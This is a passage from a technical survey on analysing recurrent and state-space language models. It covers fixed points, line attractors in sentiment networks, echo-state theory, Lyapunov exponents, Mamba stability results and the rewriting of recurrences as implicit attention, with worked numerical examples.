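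The search can also stop where the state still moves slightly. If the input to the same unit rises to 0.22, the lower two fixed points disappear, but near −0.59 the unit moves by only about 0.008 per step, and it takes about 20 steps to get from −0.7 to −0.45. Sussillo and Barak call such places slow points and argue that linearising there can still be useful. The linear term has to be larger than both the movement at the point and the quadratic term, and this condition may hold only in a ring around the point. At the slow point near −0.59, q is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would discard it.

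Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 set each bit, and the input was zero most of the time. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions each. To see what the saddles did, they gradually increased the size of a pulse that should flip one bit. The state came closer to a saddle, then crossed over to the new memory. This task suits the method because the network has time to settle at the reference input between pulses.

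### The line attractor in sentiment networks

Text has no such pauses. In the best-known test on text, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain tanh networks and update-gate networks (a simpler design with one gate) to classify sentiment. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. These were small classifiers trained for one task, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current language models.

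With x* set to zero and a threshold of 10⁻⁸, they found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network. The threshold applies to the squared movement averaged over the units, so a typical unit moves by less than 0.0001 per token. Even if that movement continued in one direction for a 175-word review, it would add up to less than 0.02, so it hardly matters for this task whether the points are exactly fixed.

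The points lay along a curve, and the curve ran in the direction that the output layer reads. To see how words move the state along it, write the Jacobian at one of the points as J_rec = RΛL, where Λ holds the eigenvalues λ_a, the columns r_a of R are the right eigenvectors and the rows ℓ_a of L are the left eigenvectors. In the linear approximation, a word x contributes the following to the state k steps later:

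the sum over a of λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

The number ℓ_a · J_inp x is how much of the word's effect enters mode a, λ_a^k is the fraction that remains after k steps, and r_a is the direction in which it is stored. The Yelp LSTM's slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens. Positive and negative words entered it with opposite signs, while neutral words barely entered it. This mode's right eigenvector pointed along the curve. The network therefore kept a running total of sentiment on an approximate line attractor.

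The linear model predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10% of the state's size. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the approximation caused the poor performance, not linearity itself.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same structure across architectures and datasets, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. A line attractor explains how a network can do as well as a model that only counts words. On Yelp, the word-counting model scored 93.4%, the LSTM 95.1% and the GRU 95.8%. This gap is consistent with the shuffling test, which revealed the use of word order. On IMDB, the word-counting model beat all four networks.

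### Why a zero input worked as the reference

The average word embedding in the Yelp study was within 0.008 of the zero vector, and linearising around the average instead of zero did not change the results. Individual embeddings could still be far from zero, since large ones can cancel in the average. But neutral words had little effect on the state, and the one-step error was modest, so for most of a review the network probably behaved much as it did at zero input.

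For a gate, a small departure means a small change in the sum inside the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a token that changes this sum by 0.2 changes the gate by at most 0.05. Larger changes matter most for long memories. A forget gate at 0.99 has a sum of about 4.6, and a token that lowers the sum by 2 lowers the gate to 0.93. If every token did this, the time constant would fall from about 100 tokens to 14.

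Ceni and colleagues prove a result that supports the method when the input departs only slightly from a constant. Suppose a network with a constant input has n fixed points, each of which strictly attracts nearby states. If the input varies but stays close enough to that constant, the network has at least n stable responses, one near each of the original points.

How far the input can move from its held value before a fixed point disappears depends on the weights. With a recurrent weight of 1.5, it takes an input of 0.21 to remove one of the tanh unit's two stable values. With a weight of 1.01, the stable values at zero input are about ±0.17, and an input of 0.0007 is enough to remove one. Ceni and colleagues drove this unit with random inputs. When the inputs were no larger than 0.0006, the unit had two stable responses. With inputs of up to 0.01, it had one, which switched between the neighbourhoods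 of the two former resting values. With inputs of up to 0.05, the single response wandered around zero.

The theorem does not cover a line attractor, whose points neither attract nor repel along the line. A word can push the state along the line, and the state then stays roughly at its new position. This is useful for adding up evidence, but small inputs can also add up to a large change in the state over a text.

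### Choosing another reference input

If part of the input stays constant throughout a task, it belongs in the reference input. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, which a constant input specified. A separate search for each input found one fixed point, which lay in the middle of the oscillation and had two unstable directions. The state never came near these points, but the rate of rotation in the linear approximation closely matched the frequency of the output. A fixed point can therefore be informative even if the network does not visit it, at least when the input is constant during the task itself.

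Smith and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a network receives two noisy signals and a constant context input that determines which one it adds up. The network has a different line attractor in each context, and the two never exist at the same time. Fixed points found with the context input set to zero would not describe either attractor.

For networks that read a small set of symbols, a researcher can hold each symbol constant in turn. DelMastro, Arora and colleagues did this in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs* (2023), for networks that had to keep track of a clock that was not part of their input. Each "day" lasted ten steps. Symbol b always led to state 2, while symbol a led to state 1 during the first half of the day and state 2 during the second.

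After training, plain networks with 32 units had one unstable fixed point for each symbol. When the input was held at one symbol, the state circled that symbol's fixed point about once every ten steps, so its position on the circle encoded the time of day. On mixed sequences, the states formed two rings, one for each possible last symbol. Early in training, the fixed points were stable, and the state spiralled into them, losing the time information. Over 15 training runs, accuracy on symbol a passed 75% at about when the largest eigenvalue at the fixed point reached magnitude 1. This is good evidence that the networks tracked time through the state's circling motion. DelMastro and colleagues report similar results for GRUs and LSTMs.

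Natural language has too many words for most researchers to analyze each one separately, so they still usually hold the input at zero. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) did this in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, for networks that sort spoken commands into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They started the search from over 25,000 visited states and again used a threshold of 10⁻⁸.

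| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks has seven stable points at zero input, but Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found that the states of 16-unit GRUs at the end of each sentence form seven clusters, one per intent. The intents therefore can't each have their own stable point. Commands are short, and the network gives its answer at the last word, whether or not its state has settled. The study locates the fixed points but doesn't establish how a changing input deflects the state between them.

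### Where frozen inputs mislead

A network with a changing input may never come near any of its frozen-input fixed points. In one example by Ceni and colleagues, a unit keeps 75% of its old value h at each step, like a GRU unit with z = 0.75, and adds 25% of tanh(0.5h + x). If x stays at 0.25, the unit settles at about 0.44, and if x stays at −0.25, it settles at about −0.44. If x alternates between these two values, the unit swings between about 0.03 and −0.03, far from both fixed points.

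Analysis with the input held constant can also miss memory that depends on a changing input. Suppose the tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.5 receives inputs of 0.75 and −0.75. If either input is held constant, the unit settles to a single value, near 0.98 or −0.98 respectively, from every starting state. A search for fixed points at either input would therefore suggest that the unit cannot retain information for long. But if the inputs alternate at every step, the unit has two stable responses, one moving between 0.92 and 0.56 and the other between −0.56 and −0.92. It can store a bit for as long as the alternation continues, because neither input lasts long enough to erase it.

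When a search finds several fixed points, the analyst also has to choose which one to linearise around at each step. The usual choice is the nearest, but it may not be the most relevant. Smith and colleagues instead train a second network, alongside the recurrent one, that maps the current state to a point to linearise around. The training penalises points that are not nearly fixed and linear paths that stray from the recurrent network's actual path. The resulting linear model can follow a whole sequence without restarting from the true state. However, the extra training can change the network the researcher wanted to explain. On a three-bit memory task, a GRU trained this way had different fixed points from an ordinary GRU, even when it started from the ordinary GRU's trained weights.

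A fixed-point search reveals little about a Mamba layer, because each mode has a single resting state for each constant input and the Jacobian is the layer's transition. Stacking layers does not add resting states, because when a stack of Mamba layers without attention receives the same token indefinitely, the bottom layer settles to a constant output, then the next layer does the same, and so on up the stack.

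The search could report fixed points that do not exist. Chae measured effective decay rates of around 10⁻⁷ per token for some modes in Mamba-370M. Such a mode moves by only 10⁻⁷ per token when it is 1 away from its resting value. This contributes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to q, far below the usual threshold, so the search would accept almost any value of that mode as fixed. By contrast, a delta-rule layer without decay has many true fixed points, because repeating a token determines only what the state holds at that token's key.

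### One map for the state and the text

The theory of driven systems replaces the frozen input with the whole text. It pairs the network's state with the text, which has a marker at the current token. At each step, the network updates its state with the marked token, and the marker moves one place to the right. The rule for updating this pair is the same at every step and for every text, and the weights determine it completely. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (Fadera, 2025) gives the formal version, called a skew product, in which the state depends on the text but the marker moves regardless of the state.

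When the input varies, a path that moves with the text plays the role of a fixed point. To find such paths, one can run the network from every possible state on the last n tokens and collect the states in which it ends. These are the states the network could be in now, given those tokens. As n grows, this set can only shrink or stay the same. The pullback attractor consists of the sets that remain as n goes to infinity, one for each position in the text.

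For example, suppose a unit's state lies between −1 and 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at every step. Knowing the last 22 tokens narrows the current state to an interval of width about 0.2, and knowing the last 44 narrows it to about 0.02. As we include more of the preceding text, the interval shrinks to a single value determined by that text, which is the echo state property again.

Fadera shows that if the update brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor for every input, the current state is a continuous function of the input history. A Mamba layer with bounded inputs meets this condition because its step sizes cannot fall below a positive minimum. Its state is therefore a function of the text it has read, and its weights determine that function.

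Looking only at the past can be misleading, though. Ceni and colleagues give an example in which the state follows

h_t = tanh(u_t h_{t-1} / (1 + |h_{t-1}|))

with u equal to 1/1.5 at all past steps and 1.5 from now on. In the past, every starting state shrinks towards zero, so the pullback attractor is zero at all times. From now on, however, zero is unstable, and the slightest disturbance sends the state to about 0.41 or −0.41.

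Their echo index avoids this problem by counting only paths that attract nearby states at a uniform rate throughout the text, past and future. The paths must together attract almost every starting state. If no finite set of paths meets both conditions, for instance because the driven network is chaotic, the index is undefined.

One can sometimes show that stable responses exist without simulating every input sequence. The earlier unit, with a weight of 1.5 and inputs that switch between 0.15 and −0.15, is an example. If its state is above 0.54, both inputs keep it above 0.54 and move different states in that region closer together. The same is true below −0.54. The unit therefore has one stable response in each region, whatever the order of the inputs.

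The input sequence still affects which response the unit reaches. Ceni and colleagues tested a version of the unit that keeps 75% of its old value at each step, running the same random sequence from two starting values. The unit went to the upper response from −0.1 and to the lower one from −0.2. With the input frozen at 0.15, both runs would have gone to the upper value, because both starting values are above the boundary for that input, which is −0.32.

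For a larger network, a researcher can estimate the index by running the same text from many starting states and counting the distinct paths that remain. Ceni and colleagues did this with a 500-unit network that had to output one of two signals depending on whether the last control pulse meant "on" or "off". With the pulses switched off, 100 random starting states converged to two responses, one for each context.

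Such a test has to last longer than the network's slowest mode takes to decay. In the Yelp LSTM, two starting states that differ along the line attractor would still be far apart after an average review. A researcher who stopped there would see many apparent responses, even if they would all merge in a longer text.

### From frozen inputs back to real sequences

Frozen-input fixed points can still help predict the echo index if each input lasts long enough. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) considers a network that reads a finite set of symbols and has only isolated stable fixed points under each one. For each stable point under one symbol, a table lists where the state settles after the input switches to each of the other symbols. A sequence of symbols then traces chains of fixed points through this table. If every symbol repeats enough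 times before the next one arrives, the network has at least as many stable responses as there are distinct chains.

With inputs of 0.15 and −0.15, for example, one chain alternates between 0.91 and 0.75, and the other between −0.75 and −0.91. They never meet, so there are at least two responses. In general, there may be more responses than chains, because applying different maps in turn can create new stable paths near the boundaries between the old ones.

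If one symbol leads every state to the same resting value, all the chains meet there, and Ashwin and Ceni prove that the echo index is 1 for long enough repetitions. The unit with inputs of 0.75 and −0.75 has two stable responses if each input arrives one, two or three times in a row before the switch, but only one if each arrives four times. The theorem is therefore more useful for control signals or slowly changing sensor readings than for language, where the same word seldom appears several times in a row.

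The input can also limit how complex the set of reachable states is. Fadera proves that, under mild conditions, the dimension of the pullback attractor cannot exceed that of the set of input sequences. For instance, if the inputs come from a smooth system with three variables, the attractor has a dimension of at most three, even in a network with thousands of units. The bound holds whether or not the network has the echo state property.

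An analyst who finds that a network's states lie near a low-dimensional surface should check whether the inputs alone could explain it. The sentiment study compared a trained and an untrained LSTM on the same 1,000 reviews. In the trained LSTM, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. The untrained LSTM's states spread over many more directions, so the low dimension in this case came from the trained weights.

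## Linearising along the sequence the network actually reads

An analyst who holds the input constant must assume that the network stays close to its resting states for that input. The alternative is to linearise at the states and inputs that occur while the network reads a real text, which gives a different pair of Jacobians at every step.

### What the two Jacobians describe

Suppose the network reads x_1, x_2 and so on and passes through the states h_1, h_2 and so on. Linearising step t around the point (h_{t-1}, x_t) gives

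δh_t ≈ J_rec,t δh_{t-1} + J_inp,t δx_t

where δ marks a small departure from the actual run. At a fixed point, the linear model describes the path of the state itself. Here the path is already known, and the linear model describes what would happen to a slightly different one. If only the input at step t changes, the state at a later step n changes by about

J_rec,n … J_rec,t+1 J_inp,t δx_t

The input Jacobian describes how a change in the input first affects the state, and the product of recurrent Jacobians describes how much of that effect remains at later steps and in which direction. In a GRU, each recurrent Jacobian includes a term for the update gate's response to the state, which is zero at every fixed point. This linear approximation holds only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is often a large change.

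The eigenvalues of the separate Jacobians no longer give the rate of decay. Suppose two Jacobians alternate, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and the other with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so repeating either one makes every disturbance die out. But their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so a disturbance can more than quadruple every two steps. An analyst therefore has to compute the product of the Jacobians in the order the network reads the text.

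### How "not" changes the effect of the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were early to look beyond fixed points, in a study of how sentiment networks use word order. Shuffling the words of a review had lowered the networks' accuracy by about 4 points, and movement along the line attractor could not explain this drop.

They began with an artificial language in which the right answer was known. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to keep a running total over random 50-word sequences. Ordinary words moved the state along a line attractor, while "extremely" pushed it off the line for one step and "not" for four. The input Jacobian was different there, so the next word had a different effect. A linear formula using the input Jacobian at the displaced state reproduced about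 92% of that word's effect on the output.

In real reviews, nobody knows in advance which words act as modifiers. To find them, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo start from a point h* on the line attractor and process one word, which gives a new state h_mod. They then compute

ΔJ = J_inp(h_mod, 0) − J_inp(h*, 0)

and measure its size by the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of the squared entries.

A made-up network with two state components shows the calculation. Let s be the running sentiment and m a context signal. Each word supplies a sentiment value v and a number n, which is 1 for "not" and 0 for every other word:

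s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 − 2m_{t-1}) v_t

m_t = 0.7 m_{t-1} + n_t

When m is 0 and there is no input, every value of s is a fixed point, so these states form a line attractor. The input Jacobian has rows (1 − 2m, 0) and (0, 1). At h* = (0, 0), the first row is (1, 0). The word "not" moves the state from h* to (0, 1), where the first row is (−1, 0). The only non-zero entry of ΔJ is −2, so "not" scores 2. From h*, "good", with v = 1, moves the state to (1, 0), where the input Jacobian is the same as at h*, so "good" scores 0 even though it changes the prediction. Immediately after "not", "good" lowers s by 1 instead of raising it. With one neutral word in between, m has fallen to 0.7 and "good" lowers s by 0.4. With two neutral words in between, "good" has almost no effect.

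Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed this score for the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp reviews, using their best network, a GRU. Most words scored low and a few scored very high. The words above an arbitrary threshold of 0.1 included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two", "worst" and "poisoning". A high score means only that the word changes the network's response to later input in some way. To see how, they multiplied ΔJ by the output weights and by the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative words. The responses hardly changed after "the". Both kinds of word had a stronger effect after "extremely", while after "not", positive words became more negative and negative words more positive.

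Although the network had learned from real text, two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in the displacements, with negators on one side of the plane and intensifiers on the other. The state returned to the line attractor within 5 to 10 tokens. The average time constants in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so about 10% of a displacement in the slower direction remains after 10 tokens, and less in the faster one. Words such as "zero" and "five", which matter in phrases like "five stars", moved the state only in the faster direction.

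To test whether the network relies on these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component along the leading three at every step. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did after shuffling, whereas removing three random directions had a negligible effect. This test gives stronger evidence than the score because it shows that the network's predictions depend on the displacements.

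The same analysis showed that the first and last words of a review count for more than those in between. The trained starting state lies far from the line attractor and amplifies the first words as "extremely" would. The last words count for more because part of each word's effect on the output fades over about 50 tokens, and the review ends before theirs has faded. Both effects are small. Removing the starting state's component in the two leading directions lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, and adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review lowered it by 0.05.

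Finally, they added these effects to a model that counts words. Each of 400 modifier words switches on extra weights for the words that follow, and these weights fade exponentially. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With start and end effects | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| With modifier words | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With both | 95.63 | 90.75 |
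| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the full version recovers 2.06 of the GRU's 2.27-point advantage, or about 91%. On IMDB it beats the GRU, so that result is weak evidence about what the GRU does.

An LSTM trained on Yelp had very similar modifier directions. A plain tanh network had none and lost no accuracy from shuffling. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect the plain network was harder to train, since in principle it could use the same mechanism.

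### Training a second network to choose the expansion point

The context-word method linearises the response to one word at a time. The linear model that Smith and colleagues train alongside a recurrent network follows it through a whole sequence instead. This Jacobian switching linear dynamical system has its own state a_t, and the second network, E, chooses where to linearise:

e_t = E(a_{t-1})

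a_t = e_t + J_rec(e_t, x*) (a_{t-1} − e_t) + J_inp(e_t, x*) (x_t − x*)

The expansion point e_t is the switching variable. An ordinary switching linear system switches among a few matrices, but e_t can vary continuously, so this system can have any number of regimes without extra parameters. Both Jacobians come from the recurrent network's weights, and x* is either zero or a context signal held constant throughout the trial.

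The training loss combines the task errors of the recurrent network and the linear model with the two penalties described earlier. Smith and colleagues gave weights of 1 to 3 to the task errors, 10 to the penalty on the distance between a_t and h_t, and 100 to the penalty on expansion points that are not approximately fixed points.

They tested the method on two synthetic tasks. In the first, a 100-unit GRU had to remember three bits. The linear model ran through each sequence without correction, yet its error was much lower than that of the standard method, which restarted from the true state at every step. It also showed how the network ignores redundant input. At each of the eight expansion points, one for each combination of bits, the slow modes responded only to pulses that would flip a bit.

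For the second task, with two noisy signals and a context input, they used a 128-unit tanh network. In each context, the linear model had one mode with an eigenvalue of 1, and the others decayed quickly. The left eigenvector of the persistent mode, which determines what enters it, pointed towards the relevant signal and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. A network trained in the ordinary way learned much the same solution, so the extra training probably did not create it.

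Co-training did change the solution on the three-bit task. An ordinary GRU had stable points with saddles between them, whereas the co-trained GRU had eight points that were only marginally stable, each with two or three eigenvalues close to 1.

The method is limited for gated networks because E receives the previous state but not the current token. The token therefore cannot affect the matrix that multiplies the old state at that step, whereas a GRU's update gate depends on the current token and can clear the state in the same step. Smith and colleagues mention giving E the current input as a possible extension. In the three-bit task, they coded positive and negative pulses as separate inputs so that the network would not have to respond nonlinearly to them, which made the task easier for a linear model.

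### Lyapunov exponents along a text

For a very long sequence, the product of Jacobians can be summed up by its average rate of growth. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

μ_max = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) log ‖J_rec,T … J_rec,1‖

where the double bars stand for the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If μ_max is −0.01, small disturbances eventually shrink by about 1% per token, which corresponds to a time constant of 100 tokens. If it is positive, they grow exponentially until the linear approximation fails. When the state also stays bounded, the network is chaotic. For the two alternating matrices above, μ_max is about 0.75, although each matrix on its own would give −0.69.

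A network with N state components has N exponents. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way to compute them. The method starts with N perpendicular vectors of length 1, multiplies them by the Jacobian at each step and records the logarithm of how much each one stretches. A QR decomposition then makes the vectors perpendicular again, since otherwise they would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction. The exponents are the averages of the recorded logarithms.

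These exponents depend on the weights and the statistics of the input, but usually not on the particular text. Vogt and colleagues explain that sequences drawn from the same stationary source share the same stability properties, while a source with stronger or weaker inputs can have different ones. A negative exponent means only that nearby states converge. The tanh unit with a weight of 1.5 and inputs of ±0.15 has two stable responses, and small disturbances shrink around both.

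Vogt and colleagues measured the exponents of LSTMs that predicted the next character of *War and Peace*. They used 10 sequences of 100 characters, and the calculation took about 4% as long as training. Among 60 networks with different learning rates and dropout rates, those whose largest exponent was closer to zero tended to predict better. This fits the idea that slower decay lets a network use older characters, although Vogt and colleagues did not test that explanation.

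The paper's Jacobian formula for these LSTM exponents differentiates the new hidden vector with respect to the old one while holding the previous cell fixed. This leaves out the direct path from cell to cell, which the forget gate controls and which carries much of an LSTM's memory. A full calculation would treat the hidden vector and the cell together as the state and give twice as many exponents.

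The equations of a GRU or an LSTM do not guarantee that the largest exponent stays below zero. The single GRU unit in the earlier example kept 90% of its old value, but its Jacobian was 1.19 because the update gate depended on the state. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found chaos in large random networks with similar gates, and a constant input could trigger it. In a chaotic network, two runs on the same text end up far apart even if their starting states are almost identical.

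### Why the largest exponent of a Mamba layer cannot be positive

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that this cannot happen in a Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 layer. In one Mamba-1 channel, the recurrent Jacobian at step t is exp(Δ_t A), and multiplying these matrices adds up the step sizes, as before:

J_rec,T … J_rec,1 = exp(A (Δ_1 + … + Δ_T))

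The mode with the smallest decay rate, λ_min, shrinks the least, so the norm of the product is exp(−λ_min (Δ_1 + … + Δ_T)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives

μ_max = −λ_min × (average step size)

The layer's largest exponent is the largest of these values across its channels. The text determines the exponent's size but cannot make it positive, because decay rates and step sizes are positive. The same argument applies to each head in Mamba-2, with |a| in place of λ_min. The exponent can reach zero only if the average step size tends to zero, in which case the layer stops forgetting.

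None of these matrices can stretch a vector, so a disturbance to the state cannot grow even for a single step, which is a stronger conclusion than the theorem's. This also holds for Mamba-3, whose rotations preserve length, and for Gated DeltaNet, whose transitions at most keep or reverse a component, even when β is allowed to reach 2.

### Does this make Mamba robust to changes in its input?

Halloran and colleagues state their theorem for small changes to both the state and the input, but in the proof they differentiate only with respect to the state. They hold the step sizes and write vectors fixed, even though a different input would change them.

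For example, suppose a mode with λ = 1 holds the value 10. A token with a step size of 0.01 leaves 9.90, while a token with a step size of 3 leaves 0.50. If neither token writes anything, replacing the first with the second changes the state by 9.40. If the layer's later inputs stay the same and have step sizes of 0.01, a gap of about 3.46 remains after 100 more tokens. The exponent is negative throughout and gives the rate at which the gap closes, but it does not limit the gap's initial size.

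In a deep model, the later inputs to a layer usually change, because they come from layers that have processed the altered token. Even with the text fixed, a disturbance can grow for a while as it passes upwards. Suppose two layers each keep 90% of their disturbance at every step, and the upper one also receives 10 times the lower one's previous disturbance. The largest exponent is log 0.9, or −0.105, but a disturbance in the lower layer grows to about 39 times its original size in the upper one after nine or ten steps. When the model generates text, a disturbance can also change the tokens it later reads, and the theorem does not cover that case.

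Halloran and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that rounding errors do not build up. They ran pretrained models at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision and compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the two common 16-bit formats, Mamba's accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points, and the Pythia Transformers' by 0.13 and 0.41. After fine-tuning, the changes were 0.10 and 0.18 points for Mamba and 0.14 and 0.28 for Pythia. These results are good evidence that lower precision is safe for Mamba, but none of the experiments altered the words of a prompt.

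Humphries and Midgley do let the step size change with the input. Their bound on the gap between two runs of one mode, given earlier for equal targets, also covers targets that differ by up to η. If the step sizes never differ by more than a factor of e^ρ, the gap is never more than

η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

where M is again the largest size the targets can have. Changing the argument of the softplus by ρ changes the step size by at most that factor, so small changes to the layer's input have a small effect at every sequence length. This supplies the part that the Lyapunov proof leaves out, but the guarantee becomes very loose for a complete block. In two small models trained on stock-market order data, the block bounds were more than 100,000 times larger than any change that Humphries and Midgley could produce by searching for harmful inputs.

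Measured sensitivity can be high despite the negative exponents. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) added random noise to the inputs of a Mamba model and a Transformer that forecast market returns. At the highest noise level, Mamba's squared error rose from 0.00184 to 0.03253, while the Transformer's rose only from 0.00183 to 0.00187. Neither model could usefully forecast returns, so the study draws no conclusion about which is more robust. A model that makes little use of its input will also react little to noise.

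### Stability when the gates jump

Gates can change abruptly from one token to the next, so stability theorems that assume smooth dynamics don't apply. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, give stability conditions that allow such jumps. They work in continuous time and treat the input as two signals, a selection signal that sets the matrices A, B and C, and a driving signal u that enters the state through B. In Mamba, both signals come from the same token.

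Their main condition uses an energy ½ hᵀQh, where Q is a positive definite matrix that may change gradually over time. When u is zero, this energy must fall at a rate of at least 2δ for every value the selection signal can take, with the same δ > 0 throughout. If B is also bounded, then

‖h(t)‖ ≤ C e^(−γ(t − t₀)) ‖h(t₀)‖ + σ(largest ‖u‖ since t₀)

Here C and γ are positive constants, and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The first term bounds the effect of the layer's starting state, which decays exponentially, and the second bounds the effect of the driving signal. This property, called input-to-state stability, holds for every sequence of selections, however abruptly they change.

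Requiring a single δ for all selections is demanding. For a Mamba layer with time measured in tokens and Q equal to the identity, λΔ_t must be at least δ for every mode and every possible input. The softplus function can come arbitrarily close to zero, so any positive lower bound must come from limits on the layer's input. In one trained model, Humphries and Midgley could guarantee only a minimum step size of about 10⁻²¹. With λ = 1, this guarantees only that the time constant is at most about 10²¹ tokens.

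The inequality also limits the size of the state in each run but not the difference between two runs, so two texts with different selections can both satisfy it and leave the layer in very different states.

Zubić and Scaramuzza turned a related, weaker condition into a training penalty. The condition requires only that the layer's stored energy never rise by more than the input supplies, apart from a small loss term. They applied the penalty to the Mamba part of a forecasting model that also has an attention branch, on seven datasets with four forecast lengths each. The penalty reduced the average violation by about 92% and barely changed accuracy on clean data.

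Zubić and Scaramuzza then corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, gaps and changes of scale. Inside the Mamba layers, the penalty still reduced the average violation from 0.023 to 0.005 and made the states slightly smaller. But forecasting error rose by about 127% with or without the penalty. They suggest that the rest of the network determines much of the effect of corrupted input, and that the model had no chance to adapt because it was trained only on clean data.

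## Rewriting the recurrence as weights between tokens

A product of recurrent Jacobians estimates how a small change at one token would affect later states. Expanding the recurrence into a sum over past inputs gives a weight for each pair of tokens, which measures how much the earlier token contributed to the layer's output at the later one on a given text. Researchers call these weights implicit attention because they form a matrix that can be studied like a Transformer's attention weights.

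### The LSTM cell as a weighted sum

The update c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ n_t contains the previous cell, which one can replace with its own update, and so on back to the first token. If the cell starts at zero, the result is

c_t = the sum over j of (f_t ⊙ … ⊙ f_{j+1} ⊙ i_j) ⊙ n_j

The weight on each past candidate is its input gate multiplied by all later forget gates. Suppose one cell component has candidates 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6 at three tokens, input gates 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and forget gates 0.9 and 0.5 at the second and third tokens. The first candidate's weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, the second's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the third's is 0.8. The cell's value is the weighted sum of the candidates, 0.324 − 0.125 + 0.48 = 0.679.

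*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to compare the LSTM with attention. An attention head has a single weight for each pair of tokens, while an LSTM has a separate weight for each component of the cell. An LSTM's weight on a past token can only fall as more tokens arrive, which favours recent words. Its weights need not add up to 1, and in the example they add up to 1.455. In a GRU, where the same gate controls keeping and writing, the weights and the initial state's share add up to 1.

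The formula is exact for given gates and candidates. But an LSTM computes both from the previous hidden vector as well as the current token. If a different first token had changed the second candidate from −0.5 to 0.3, the whole change in that term would be assigned to the second token. The weights apply to candidates, which may already contain information from earlier tokens.

### Which parts of the LSTM could be removed

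Levy and colleagues suspected that the weighted sum accounted for most of the LSTM's performance. They trained simplified LSTMs on four language tasks, using settings that other researchers had tuned for the full LSTM, which put the simplified versions at a disadvantage. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank (lower is better), overlap with the correct answer on the SQuAD question-answering test, accuracy in labelling grammatical relations, and BLEU, a translation score.

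| Version | Perplexity | Answers | Grammar | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 77.5 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Candidate computed from the current input only | 76.0 | 78.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| The same, without an output gate | 78.5 | 77.2 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and gates computed from the current input only | 82.9 | 76.6 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| No gates or memory cell | 126.1 | 73.3 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

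Making the candidate a linear function of the current input barely reduced performance. In that version, each term of the sum is a weight times a fixed function of one layer input, and context enters the cell only through the weights. Also removing the state from the gates reduced performance somewhat more. The resulting model is close to a selective layer, with a cell that is linear in its state and gates that depend only on the input.

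These results show that a network trained without a recurrent candidate can do as well as one that has it. A trained LSTM that has a recurrent candidate may still use it, so anyone interpreting an ordinary LSTM still has to treat the candidates as mixtures of several words.

### The expansion for a selective layer

In a Mamba layer, neither the gates nor the written content depend on the layer's state, so this difficulty disappears within the layer. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expand one channel in the same way. If the state starts at zero, the output is the sum over j of w_{t,j} x_j, with

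w_{t,j} = C_t exp(A (Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_t)) Δ_j B_j

The terms, from right to left, are what token j writes per unit of content, what remains of it after the intervening transitions, and how strongly token t's read vector picks it up.

The example channel has one mode, with A = −1, and B and C equal 1 at every token. The four tokens have step sizes 0.1, 0.2, 2 and 0.1, so the third affects the state much more than the others. The table gives the weight of each earlier token in each output.

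| Output at | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.100 | | | |
| Token 2 | 0.082 | 0.200 | | |
| Token 3 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 2.000 | |
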